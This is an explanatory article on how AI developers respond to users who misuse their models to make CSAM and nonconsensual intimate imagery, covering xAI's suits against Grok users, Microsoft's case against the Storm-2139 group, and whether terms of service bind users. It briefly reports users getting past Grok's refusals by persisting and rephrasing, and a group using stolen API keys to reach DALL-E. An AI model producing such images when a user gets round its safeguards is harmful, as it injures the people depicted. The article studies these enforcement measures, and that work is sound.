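# Suing and banning users as a way to control AI misuse

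## What a developer can do about a user who misuses its model

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, set rules for using them in their terms of service, the contract that a developer says users accept by using its product. The list of forbidden uses is usually called the acceptable use policy. Misuse means using an AI system to make material or do things that are illegal, harmful or against the developer's rules. It includes fraud and hacking, but the debate over suing users grew out of two kinds of images. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes AI-generated images where the law covers them. Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person that somebody makes or shares without that person's consent.

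A developer that finds misuse can change the product or act against the user. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further than developers usually do and sued a man for using its chatbot, Grok, to make CSAM. The case is one of the first that an AI company has brought against its own user over explicit material, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026).

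### From refusal to lawsuit

A lawsuit is the last of several measures a developer can take. Later measures generally reach fewer people and require the developer to know more.

| Measure | When it acts | What it requires | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the request | Before the user gets any output | A model or filter that detects the misuse | Everyone who asks, known or unknown |
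| Warning | Before the next attempt | A rule, and a way to tell users about it | Anyone who reads the warning and believes it |
| Suspension | After a detected violation | Logs that tie the violation to an account | One account, often for a limited time |
| Ban | After a detected violation | The same logs, plus some way to spot a returning user | One account, permanently |
| Report to the authorities | After the violation, sometimes long after | The material, and details that identify a person | Someone whom police can find and charge |
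| Civil suit | Usually months after | A named defendant, evidence, a legal claim and a court with power over the defendant | One person or group at a time |

Refusal is one of several model-level safeguards, which stop harmful output before it reaches the user. A developer can train the model to decline, filter requests or finished images, or switch a feature off altogether. These measures work without identifying the user. But a safeguard has to catch the misuse every time, because a user who is refused can try again. xAI describes this in its lawsuit against Terry Harwood of South Carolina. Grok "refused to follow the prompts", in a passage quoted in The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), but Harwood allegedly persisted until he got the images.

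A developer can warn users in the chat window, by email or through a public statement from the company's owner. A warning costs almost nothing to issue, but it takes nothing away from the user, so it deters misuse only to the extent that people expect penalties to follow.

A suspension or ban takes away a misuser's account, but the person may return under a new one, which is known as ban evasion. xAI alleges that Harwood "opened multiple xAI accounts using false identities", which suggests that losing any one account might have meant little to him. Someone who cannot get back in may also continue the misuse with another company's service, or with a model that runs on a home computer and has no accounts to close. Researchers call this displacement. A developer cannot detect it from its own logs, because a user who has moved elsewhere disappears from them just as one who has given up does.

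A developer can report a user to the authorities. In the United States, federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them on to police. Federal law has no equivalent reporting requirement for sexual images of adults.

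How much a report helps depends on what the company puts in it. Fernández (2026), xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, defended the company's record in an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley. Fernández acknowledged that in late 2025 NCMEC had told xAI its reports lacked details that would help police pursue offenders. By January 10, 2026, the company had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller information. Fernández wrote that every report since the start of 2026 has included names, email addresses and phone numbers where xAI has them. The company also added IP addresses and session data, which investigators can use to work out where a user was, and it keeps the data for twelve months.

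Plaintiffs in a class action dispute how much has changed. Michigan Public (2026) reported in July that new plaintiffs accuse xAI of sharing too little with the authorities about an alleged perpetrator. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reproduces a passage alleging that xAI sent NCMEC a tip in February 2026 containing only the original, authentic photograph of a child, and then did not respond when police asked for the thousands of generated images and the IP address. No court has tested the allegation, and it is hard to reconcile with Fernández's letter. If it is true, a company can file a report, and count it in its totals, without giving police the information they need to find the suspect.

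A civil suit is the most demanding option for a developer, which must first identify the user. In Harwood's case, the police had already done so, arresting him in February, five months before xAI sued. The company wants damages and a court order permanently barring him from its platform. It also relies on an indemnification clause, a contract term under which the user promises to cover the developer's losses and legal costs arising from the user's conduct. On xAI's reading, Harwood would have to pay if his alleged victims sued the company. But a private individual facing criminal charges may well be judgment-proof, meaning he has too few assets to meet a court award.

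### Deterrence and incapacitation

These measures can prevent misuse through deterrence or incapacitation, and people who argue about them often confuse the two. Deterrence works through fear of a sanction. For example, someone reads that xAI has sued a user and decides not to risk making a harmful request. Incapacitation removes the means to act. Once the developer closes an account, its owner cannot make the request with that account, even if he doesn't fear a lawsuit.

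xAI's suit aims at both. The order barring Harwood from the platform would incapacitate him, at least if the company can recognise him when he tries to return. The damages could do more to deter, and mainly to deter other people, since he already faces prosecution.

The number of accounts a developer has closed is some evidence of incapacitation, but deterrence is harder to measure because nobody can count the requests that users were too afraid to make. To find deterrence, a researcher has to compare how people behave with and without the threat, or before and after it, and rule out other reasons for any change. A large number of bans is compatible with strong deterrence or none, and may simply mean that many people are breaking the rules.

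### Three kinds of defendant

The user discussed so far is an ordinary account holder who signs up, accepts the terms and uses the product as the developer offers it. Harwood is an example, despite the false names. All six measures can apply to such a person, and the developer can sue for breach of contract because a contract exists, or at least the developer says one does.

Some intruders misuse a model through somebody else's access. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) compares Harwood's case with a suit that Microsoft brought in 2024 against a group it accused of stealing API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software call a model. Microsoft said the group had used the keys to make harmful images, including NCII of celebrities, with the DALL-E image generator on its Azure cloud service. Banning the account cuts off the stolen key, but the account belongs to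 a customer who is also a victim. A contract claim is a poor fit for intruders, who may never have agreed to any terms. Laws against computer intrusion fit better, and a suit under them doesn't have to settle the harder question of what a paying customer may do with a feature the company sold. Tech Brew found no evidence that Harwood had hacked Grok.

A user may also be a business that builds a harmful service on top of a model. It pays the developer for access and sells the output to its own customers, whose names the developer may never learn. The law firm Lieff Cabraser, which represents three victims in the class action against xAI, alleges that xAI profited from CSAM made with its image generator, partly by licensing the technology to third-party apps. Such an arrangement would give a developer unusual power, because the developer could shut out all of an app's customers by ending one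 contract, and a company is more likely than a lone user to have enough money to be worth suing. But the developer would be in an awkward position in court, since it had been taking a share of the revenue.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

xAI sued Harwood more than six months after the events that made Grok notorious. The chatbot has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. From December 2024, as KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) recounts, paying subscribers could tag that account under a post and ask for a change to a picture, and Grok would publish the result as a reply. In December 2025 X opened image generation to all its users, and late that month Musk announced a feature for editing any posted image with one click.

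Users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. On December 31, Musk joined in by posting a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 Grok images on X in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting December 31.

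The most quoted estimate of how many of these images were sexual comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between December 29 and January 8. It used an AI classifier to identify photorealistic sexualised images of people. The classifier had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that were correct with the share of true cases it caught. To find images of children, the Center used an AI-assisted search, and researchers then checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18. The Center found 12,995 sexualised images, 65% of the sample, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaled up to all the images, that is about 3 million sexualised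 images in eleven days, including about 23,000 of children.

The definition behind these numbers is broad enough to include any realistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. The Center did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many people had consented or how many pictures were already sexualised. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised output, not of victims or illegal images. The figure for children is based on 101 pictures, and sampling error alone would give it a range of very roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

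Other counts were somewhat lower. Conger and colleagues, who counted only sexualised images of women, used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images and estimated the share at 41% or more, or at least 1.8 million images in all. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covered more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. It also estimated that 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger, four times the Center's figure for children. But that 2% includes 18-year-olds and non-sexual images, and it relies on an AI model's judgement of age.

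X first responded publicly by warning users. On January 3, a day after India's technology ministry ordered X to take down unlawful material, Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would suffer "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". He added "We're not kidding" in a post the same day, which International Business Times UK's *'Not Kidding'* (2026) reproduces. X's Safety account listed the consequences as removal of the content, permanent suspension, and work with law enforcement "as necessary". Two days later, Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that X had announced penalties for users but no change to Grok.

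X then restricted image generation to paying users on January 8, which sharply reduced the number of images. On January 14 it added technical limits on undressing people in pictures.

The warning did not stop everyone. A New Jersey man who is a plaintiff in a California suit says he posted a photograph on January 4 and found two altered versions of it the next day. The warning may have stopped some people, but the Center's eleven-day total does not show whether it did, because it combines the days before and after January 3. In July xAI opened its complaint against Harwood with a screenshot of Musk's post, presenting the lawsuit as the promised consequence.

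The people in the pictures have mostly sought a remedy from the company instead. *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex* (Nolan, 2026) describes one, a writer and commentator who sued xAI in January over sexualised images that X users had made from her photographs. She said that the more she spoke about the images, the more of them users made. In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, according to *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (Scripps News, 2026) and *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026).

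Does the threat of a ban, an arrest or a lawsuit deter people from misusing a model, when most of them probably expect nobody to notice? If it does, does it prevent more harm than a safeguard that refuses the request from everyone? And when a developer wins a case against a user, is the user, the developer or both liable to the person shown in the picture?

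## Lawsuits AI developers have brought against users

Few technology companies have sued users over AI-generated material. xAI's suit against Harwood is the best documented case. Defendants in the other cases include an Arkansas photographer who also faces criminal charges, an international hacking group, and a woman who appears in the images but did not make them.

### xAI v. Harwood

xAI filed its 12-page complaint on July 14, 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas. The most detailed account of the allegations is in Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The company alleges that between December 8, 2025, and February 18, 2026, Harwood, who is 67, uploaded ordinary photographs of numerous adults and minors to two xAI accounts and asked Grok to sexualise them.

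If those dates are right, Harwood carried on for more than six weeks after Musk warned users on January 3 that they would face consequences, and for five weeks after X restricted the undressing of people in pictures. But those restrictions covered the Grok account on X, and Virginia's attorney general alleges that Grok's separate app and website kept producing such images. Harwood had xAI accounts, so he may have been using the app or website all along. It is also unclear whether he was evading a ban. xAI alleges that he used false identities, but the published extracts from its complaint don't mention that it closed one account before he opened another, so he may just have been hiding who he was.

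The alleged use stopped in the month Harwood was arrested. Maruf reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that police arrested him along with three other men. South Carolina's attorney general announced the arrest on March 9 as part of a task force's work on internet crimes against children. Prosecutors charged Harwood with three counts of second-degree sexual exploitation of a minor and five counts in the third degree. Each count carries up to ten years in prison under state law.

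xAI's main legal claim is breach of contract. Its argument is that Harwood accepted the terms of service, broke them and harmed the company by doing so. Techdirt reproduces the two breaches that the company spells out. One is using Grok to violate people's privacy or their right to control the use of their likeness, and the other is sexualising children. As for the harm, xAI says in a passage quoted by Reuters that Harwood exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage". The company has not put a figure on either.

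xAI is asking the court for damages, indemnification, a declaration that Harwood broke the terms, and a permanent injunction barring him from Grok.

The injunction would add a legal penalty to an ordinary ban. A banned user who opened a new account would be violating a court order as well as the company's rules, and could be fined or jailed for contempt of court.

The indemnification clause is much broader than Harwood's case requires. It makes the user responsible for claims and costs "arising out of or in any way related to" breaking the rules, using the service at all, or anything the model produces for the user. Read literally, the clause could make someone who had followed every rule pay if Grok's answer led a third party to sue. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, argues that nothing in xAI's reasoning limits the breach claim to crimes, so the company could bring the same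 kind of suit over a violation that broke no law. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce either reading.

In July, Masnick found no sign that any of Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI, and could not see what the company hoped to gain from the clause. xAI may want a declaration now so that, if a victim did sue, it could go back to Harwood with a ruling that he had broken the contract and argue only about the amount he owed. The ruling would be worth little if Harwood has no money, but asking for it takes little effort.

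xAI's descriptions of Grok are somewhat inconsistent. Tech Brew quotes the company calling Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", but xAI's case against Harwood relies on the safeguards he allegedly got around. A tool that refuses some requests is not neutral in the way a camera is. xAI needs to cite the safeguards because they make Harwood's conduct look deliberate, but citing them also raises the question of why they failed when he kept rephrasing his requests.

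xAI brought the case in the court's Wichita Falls division, and it went to Judge Reed O'Connor, whom Masnick describes as Musk's favourite judge. When xAI tried to move a different dispute to the same district, the law professor Eric Goldman told KQED that the company was doing "a form of judge shopping", meaning that it had picked a court where it expected sympathetic judges. For a defendant in South Carolina who is also fighting criminal charges, a distant court makes it harder to mount a defence.

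Harwood had not publicly responded to the complaint when The Next Web covered it two days after the filing. No judgment in the case had been reported by early December 2026.

### Bloodworth and a third defendant

xAI's next known suit, in August, was against Russell Bloodworth, a photographer in Bentonville, Arkansas. Police had arrested him on June 10. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1619*, he allegedly gave Grok pictures of a 10-year-old client and other minors and used it to make and spread CSAM. Police reportedly found about 1,700 abuse images and videos on his phone. He faces more than 200 charges, according to the OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026), an AI-written summary that also gives the basis of xAI's suit as violation of its terms of service.

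Schonauer (2026), in *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok*, reports that xAI argues Bloodworth is responsible for the images, which is similar to its position against Harwood. Accounts of the Bloodworth case do not specify the remedies xAI wants, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

Unlike in Harwood's case, families had already sued xAI when it sued Bloodworth. On July 23, Potts Law Firm (2026) announced a suit against xAI on behalf of a family whose child allegedly appeared in the Bentonville images. On August 14, the firm announced its fourth suit against xAI, on behalf of a 16-year-old boy. Reports of xAI's suit against Bloodworth appeared a week later.

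The families' suits against xAI may have led it to sue Bloodworth sooner, but they can't be the only reason it sues users, because it also sued Harwood, whose alleged victims had not sued anyone. A company facing several claims has an obvious reason to bring in someone else to share the cost, and the dates fit that explanation. They are also consistent with xAI waiting for the police to identify a suspect and then needing some weeks to prepare a complaint. xAI sued Bloodworth about two months after the arrest and Harwood about five months after.

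The value of an indemnity would differ between the two cases. In its suit against Harwood, xAI asks for an indemnity against claims that may never be brought. If it seeks the same from Bloodworth, he would have existing claims to cover. There may be far too many for one photographer to pay, particularly one who has to fund a defence against 200 charges.

By November 23, when Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies, xAI had brought "at least three federal lawsuits against users", according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026), which carries Associated Press reporting. Two of these are presumably the suits against Harwood and Bloodworth, though the article doesn't name the defendants, and coverage of those two cases doesn't identify the third. The third defendant is probably not Ashley St. Clair, whom xAI sued in January, because the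 article describes all three as people accused of creating sexual images, and xAI doesn't accuse her of that.

xAI's own statement that day, which Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reproduces at length, blamed people who had broken its terms "deliberately". The company mentioned taking action against accounts and notifying the police, and called for offenders to be prosecuted. It did not mention its lawsuits, except perhaps in a promise to pursue offenders by "all available means". If xAI wanted would-be misusers to fear being sued, this was an odd moment to leave it out, with reporters in several countries about to quote the statement.

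### xAI v. St. Clair

St. Clair's case should be considered separately from the others. She is the mother of one of Musk's children, and in January 2026 she sued xAI in New York over Grok's images of her. xAI moved her case from state to federal court and sued her in Texas on the same day, according to NewsNation's *Mother of Elon Musk’s child sues his AI company*.

xAI relies on a forum-selection clause, a contract term that fixes where disputes must be brought, which in X's terms is the courts in Texas. xAI argues that St. Clair accepted the terms as a user and broke them by suing in New York, and it wants money from her for the breach. NewsNation describes the sum as undisclosed, while Delouya and Gold, in *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*, put it at $75,000. Both reports probably describe the same claim. When the parties come from different states, a federal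 court can usually hear the case only if more than $75,000 is at stake, so plaintiffs routinely plead that amount without saying how much they actually want.

A company that thinks it has been sued in the wrong court would normally ask that court to transfer or dismiss the case, and xAI could do this in New York. By also suing St. Clair, xAI gave her a second case to defend and put her at risk of having to pay for going to court at all.

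This case also went to Judge O'Connor. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair* (2026) records that in April St Clair asked him to dismiss it, calling it "jurisdictional bullying" and an attempt to use the clause to get ahead of her own suit. In the latest reported step, xAI asked the court to let the case continue, arguing that the dispute belongs in Texas, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

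This suit may deter people who appear in Grok's images from suing xAI. Many of them have X accounts, since users often found the photographs on X, so they may have accepted the same clause. A victim who has never had an account would be in a stronger position to refuse its terms. The suit doesn't discourage the users who made the pictures of St. Clair, since none of them is a defendant.

### Microsoft and the Storm-2139 group

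Microsoft sued in December 2024, a year and a half before xAI sued Harwood, and used a different kind of law. It filed against ten unidentified people in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. American courts let a plaintiff list unknown defendants as "John Doe" and substitute their real names once it has identified them.

Microsoft alleged that three of the ten defendants ran a service that sold access to its AI tools, and that the other seven were customers. The operators allegedly collected API keys stolen from companies that paid for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They built software that let people with no technical skill use those keys to send requests to DALL-E, an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosted. Microsoft said it noticed the stolen keys in July 2024. It later named the wider group Storm-2139, under its naming system for hackers.

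Microsoft's claims were mostly about intrusion. They included claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections, and a federal racketeering law. Microsoft sought damages and an order to stop the operation. Before any defendant had appeared in court, the judge let the company seize a website the group depended on.

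The seizure interrupted the service and gave Microsoft evidence about who was behind it. In February 2025 the company amended its complaint to name four people, living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, in Illinois and Florida, but was withholding their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It also said it was preparing to refer members of the group to the police in several countries. Microsoft was using a civil suit to find suspects for the police, whereas in Harwood's case the company sued after the police had found the suspect.

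That makes lawsuits more useful against misusers than xAI's cases suggest. A developer can sue before anyone is arrested, and without knowing the person's name, if it has some evidence to show a judge. But it has to be willing to pay for a long investigation, which is easier to justify when the target is a business selling stolen access than when it is one person with a chatbot account.

Microsoft also said that after the court papers became public in January 2025, members discussed in the group's online channels which of them were the John Does. It said that some published the names, personal details and photographs of its lawyers, and that others, or people it suspected of being members, wrote to the lawyers to blame someone else in the group.

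These messages are the closest any of the cases comes to direct evidence that a lawsuit frightened misusers. Some members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse their friends, which people who expect no consequences don't usually do. But Microsoft brought the case and chose which messages to describe. The members were also reacting to a seizure that had already cut off their service, so it is hard to tell fear of being sued from a reaction to losing the website. Frightened members may also have carried on more carefully. Microsoft did not report how many members stopped making such images, or how many switched to another seller of stolen keys or to a model they could run at home.

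### Meta and the CrushAI advertisements

In June 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind CrushAI, in Hong Kong. CrushAI was a "nudify" app, which used AI to make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. Meta asked for an order to stop the company advertising the app on Meta's platforms. It said it had repeatedly removed the advertisements and that Joy Timeline had kept finding ways to get new ones through Meta's ad review.

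Meta develops AI models, but it did not sue as the developer of the model that made these pictures. Joy Timeline was one of its advertisers. The case is relevant here because it concerns a business that makes money from NCII, and Meta had some leverage over that business. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes the newsletter *Faked Up*, had counted more than 8,000 CrushAI advertisements on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of 2025, and estimated that about 90% of the traffic to the app's websites came from Facebook and Instagram. If that estimate is right, blocking the advertisements would have hurt the app more than most fines.

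Meta had been the main source of customers for Joy Timeline's app. Its filters had let through thousands of ads for the app, a product Meta prohibited, and Meta sued after removing the ads failed to stop them from reappearing. An order from a Hong Kong court could bind Joy Timeline, but not other companies that sell similar apps.

### Whether Harwood's case was the first

News reports differed on whether the suit against Harwood was the first of its kind. Tech Brew called it "likely the first time an AI lab has sued one of its users" for how they used its product. The Next Web understood it to be the first suit by an AI company against a user "over what its own system produced". Reuters, Maruf and PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) more cautiously called it "one of the first".

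The careful wording was wise because of the seven customers in Microsoft's suit. They were ordinary end users in the sense that they allegedly typed in requests and got pictures back, and Microsoft sued them for it 19 months before xAI sued Harwood. But they had no accounts and reached DALL-E through keys stolen from Microsoft's real customers, and Microsoft had not developed the model. St. Clair was an X user when xAI sued her, but the suit was about where she had filed a lawsuit, not her use of Grok. Joy Timeline's contract with Meta was for advertising.

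A narrow version of the claim holds up, since no earlier case is known in which an AI developer sued its own account holder over what its own model had made for him. Unlike Microsoft's defendants, Harwood had permission to use the product. This difference matters more for the law than for deterrence, because someone wondering whether a technology company would sue an individual over AI images could have found an example in January 2025.

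Suing users for breaking the terms of service is older still. Masnick could not recall a platform suing a user "for using their own tools", but Twitch, the live-streaming service, came close in September 2021. It sued two people in federal court in Northern California over "hate raids", in which many automated accounts flood a streamer's chat with abuse. Twitch alleged that the two had targeted Black and LGBTQ streamers and had returned under new accounts each time it suspended them. It knew them only by their usernames and believed they lived in the Netherlands and Austria. Like xAI, Twitch based its suit on breach of its terms.

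Two months later the games platform Roblox sued a YouTuber known as Ruben Sim in the same district. Roblox had banned him years earlier. It alleged that he kept returning through other people's accounts, harassed its users and staff, and made false terrorist threats that interrupted its developers' conference in San Francisco. It asked for $1.6 million. In January 2022 the two sides settled for $150,000 and an order keeping him off the platform.

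These cases are a better guide than Microsoft's to what xAI might get from Harwood. In both, the company had a contract with the defendant and sued because its bans had not worked. Roblox received less than a tenth of what it had asked for, but it got a court order backing its ban. Because the parties settled, the court did not rule on whether breaking a platform's rules is enough to make a user pay. Roblox also had a measurable loss, because a conference had to stop while police searched the building. xAI's suit so far lacks such a loss.

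### Targets, timing and outcomes

| Suit | Filed | Defendant | Known arrest before the suit | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft v. Storm-2139 members | December 2024 | Alleged sellers and buyers of stolen access | None | Website seized; four people named |
| Meta v. Joy Timeline | June 2025 | Company advertising a nudify app | None | Suit announced |
| xAI v. St. Clair | January 2026 | Woman depicted in Grok images | None; not accused of any crime | xAI opposing her request to dismiss |
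| xAI v. Harwood | July 2026 | Account holder | Yes, about five months before | Complaint filed |
| xAI v. Bloodworth | August 2026 | Photographer accused of making CSAM with Grok | Yes, about two months before | Complaint filed |

Both men xAI is known to have sued over images were already facing criminal charges. Waiting for charges makes practical sense because by then the police have identified a suspect, prosecutors think the evidence is strong enough to charge him, and the public is unlikely to take his side. But it means the suits have not yet reached anyone the criminal law had missed.

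These lawsuits are also rare. xAI told the court in July that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026. With three suits, that is roughly one for every 17,000 suspensions. The ratio is crude because many suspended users may have done nothing as serious as the people sued, one person can hold several accounts, and xAI may sue more people later. Even so, a user who knew these figures would have little reason to expect a lawsuit.

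None of this settles whether the suits deter anyone. Harwood's alleged conduct ended in February and Bloodworth was arrested in June, both before xAI had sued any user over images, so their cases are not evidence that lawsuits fail to deter. Court files also don't record people who read about Harwood in July and decided not to try the same thing. xAI could check its logs to see whether the rate of prohibited requests fell after the news came out, but it has not published such a comparison, and the changes it was making to its filters that year could also have lowered the rate.

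The choice of defendants also limits how much the lawsuits can deter misuse. Someone in South Carolina who is tempted to make CSAM already risks up to ten years in prison on each count, and a claim for unspecified damages adds little to that. A civil suit could add more where criminal law prohibits less. For instance, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of an adult without consent, but not to make and keep them. xAI accuses Harwood of sexualising adults as well as children, but it is not known to have sued anyone solely over images of adults, which made up most of the pictures in January.

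## Whether terms of service hold up in court

xAI can collect damages from Harwood for breaking its terms only if those terms are a contract that binds him. A developer that sues a user for breach has to prove that the two sides made a contract, that the user broke it and that the breach caused a loss. It also has to ask for a remedy the law allows. Texas law will probably decide most of this in Harwood's case, because xAI's *Terms of Service* specify it for disputes with consumers.

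### Notice and consent

Few people read terms of service before accepting them, but in American courts the terms can bind even a user who never opened them, provided that the website gave reasonable notice of them and the user did something that showed agreement. FKKS's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a law firm's guide, compares the common designs on this basis. Courts routinely enforce a clickwrap, which requires the user to tick a box or press a button to accept the terms. They rarely enforce a browsewrap, which is only a link somewhere on the site. A sign-in wrap falls between the two, with a line near the sign-up button telling users that they agree by continuing.

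Grok used a sign-in wrap, and on August 13, 2026, a federal judge in San Jose ruled that it gave users too little notice of the terms. Austin Skaggs, a Californian, had filed a proposed class action accusing xAI of disclosing users' private queries to third parties. xAI asked Judge Beth Labson Freeman to move the case to Texas under the forum-selection clause in its terms, and Skaggs replied that he had no notice of the clause.

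PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026) describes the page on which Skaggs signed up in September 2025. The page had a black background and four buttons for joining through X, email, Apple or Google. A line for people who already had an account appeared below the buttons, followed by empty space. A grey sentence at the very bottom said that anyone who continued agreed to xAI's terms. Freeman reasoned that a new user would stop reading at the line about existing accounts, because it didn't apply to them. The link to the terms was white and underlined, but she found that the white barely stood out from the light grey text around it. The page's heading was also white, and only Google's logo was in colour.

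xAI also argued that Skaggs had agreed again whenever he sent Grok a message, because the chat page carried a similar notice. It told the court that this notice was directly beneath the box where users type. Freeman called that "patently untrue". The box was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom, with nothing in between to lead the eye down.

Freeman agreed with the company on one point, that Skaggs should have expected some terms to apply, because he had opened an account when he didn't need one and had used it repeatedly for sensitive matters. But this did not make up for the faint notice.

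The dispute was only about where to hold the case, but the same reasoning would make xAI's other terms unenforceable, because a user who made no contract never promised to follow the acceptable use policy or to indemnify the company. xAI's current terms send a dispute to arbitration if the forum clause fails, but that requirement also applies only if the user agreed to the terms.

Harwood could argue the same thing. His alleged use of Grok began three months after Skaggs signed up, so he may have seen the same page, though published accounts of the complaint don't describe how he registered. If he made no contract, xAI would also need another reason for suing a South Carolina man in Texas, since its simplest one is that he consented in the terms. The clause also may not cover the court xAI chose, which is in Wichita Falls, outside Tarrant County. PPC Land quotes a 2025 version that names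 only the courts in Tarrant County. The version that added the rest of the Northern District took effect on April 10, 2026, after Harwood's alleged use had ended.

Judge O'Connor doesn't have to follow Freeman, who was applying California contract law. Faint type also wouldn't help a user who actually knew about the terms, and xAI may have evidence that Harwood did. Grok's refusals alone wouldn't prove that, because he could have learned from them that Grok wouldn't make certain pictures without learning that he had a contract with xAI. Harwood may also never raise the point. If he doesn't answer the complaint, the court can treat its factual allegations as admitted and enter a default judgment, and xAI would win without much of a test of its terms.

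### The rulings in xAI's favour

xAI cited five decisions in which judges had enforced its own Texas clause or that of X. Freeman distinguished all of them from Skaggs's case.

| Case | Date | Evidence that the user had notice | Texas clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams v. X Corp. | October 2025 | Judge did not address the question | Enforced |
| Eliza Labs v. X Corp. | October 2025 | Plaintiff admitted seeing the terms | Enforced |
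| Doe v. X Corp. | November 2025 | Blue links between the buttons, a month-long banner, press coverage | Enforced |
| Taddeo-Waite v. X Corp. | November 2025 | Blue links between the buttons | Enforced |
| St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings | June 2026 | Plaintiff admitted seeing the terms | Enforced |
| Skaggs v. X.AI | August 2026 | White links in grey text, away from the buttons | Not enforced |

These results conflict less than the five-to-one count suggests, because no judge in the five cases held a user to terms behind a faint link that the user denied seeing. Eliza Labs lost because it could not show "grave inconvenience", according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). St. Clair lost the New York forum she wanted because of her admission, and Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that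 a judge then refused to pause the transfer while she appealed.

A company also needs records of what its pages looked like on the day a user joined. Goldman (2025) mocked Twitter in *Twitter's TOS Formation Upheld* for relying on a screenshot from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Twitter won anyway, but the two sides had been confused about which screen applied.

Courts are less predictable when a company changes its terms after a user has joined. Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent on this issue". In the California class action over sexualised images, xAI says that three plaintiffs who use X each clicked a "Got it" button twice on a notice of updated terms. Their lawyers reply that one of them joined in March 2009, when the terms didn't bind users to future revisions.

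Terms that a company can change whenever it likes may not hold up even if users ticked a box to accept them. In *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, Goldman describes a ruling that the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit made two days before Freeman's. Tenants had ticked a box accepting a rent-payment website's terms, but the company could change those terms without telling them. Applying Maryland law, the judges held that the arbitration clause was therefore not a real promise.

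Goldman thinks xAI's sign-up page is "clearly deficient, but in easily avoidable ways", and the obvious fix is a box that users must tick. So for developers generally, notice is mostly a problem with existing accounts, because a redesigned page can't create a contract with someone who stopped using the product before the change.

### Breach and loss

If Harwood did make a contract, the breach should be fairly easy to prove. xAI only has to show that he probably used Grok to sexualise children, a lower standard than prosecutors have to meet, and a conviction would usually prevent him from denying the same facts in the civil case. xAI would still have to tie him to accounts opened under false names. A breach involving the images of adults could be harder to prove. The complaint, as Techdirt reproduces it, quotes a rule against "undressing or nudifying real persons", but xAI needs to show that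 the rule was in force between December and February.

Proving loss is a weaker part of xAI's case. The legal risk it alleges is not yet a cost, because no one is known to have sued it over Harwood's images. To recover damages for harm to its reputation, the company would need evidence that customers or advertisers left because of him, which is difficult to show when other users were making millions of sexualised images. The time its staff spent investigating his accounts is probably the easiest loss to prove, but it is probably small. In their law review article *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) expected damages of this kind to be "hard to ascertain".

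A company that proves no loss may also have to pay its own lawyers. Texas law lets the winner of a contract case recover legal fees from the other side, but only if it also wins damages. A developer could avoid some of these problems by setting a fixed sum for each violation in its terms. X did this in terms that took effect in November 2024, which set damages of $15,000 for every million posts scraped (copied automatically). Courts enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable forecast of a loss that is hard to measure, but not if it is a penalty. A sum large enough to frighten users could be challenged as a penalty.

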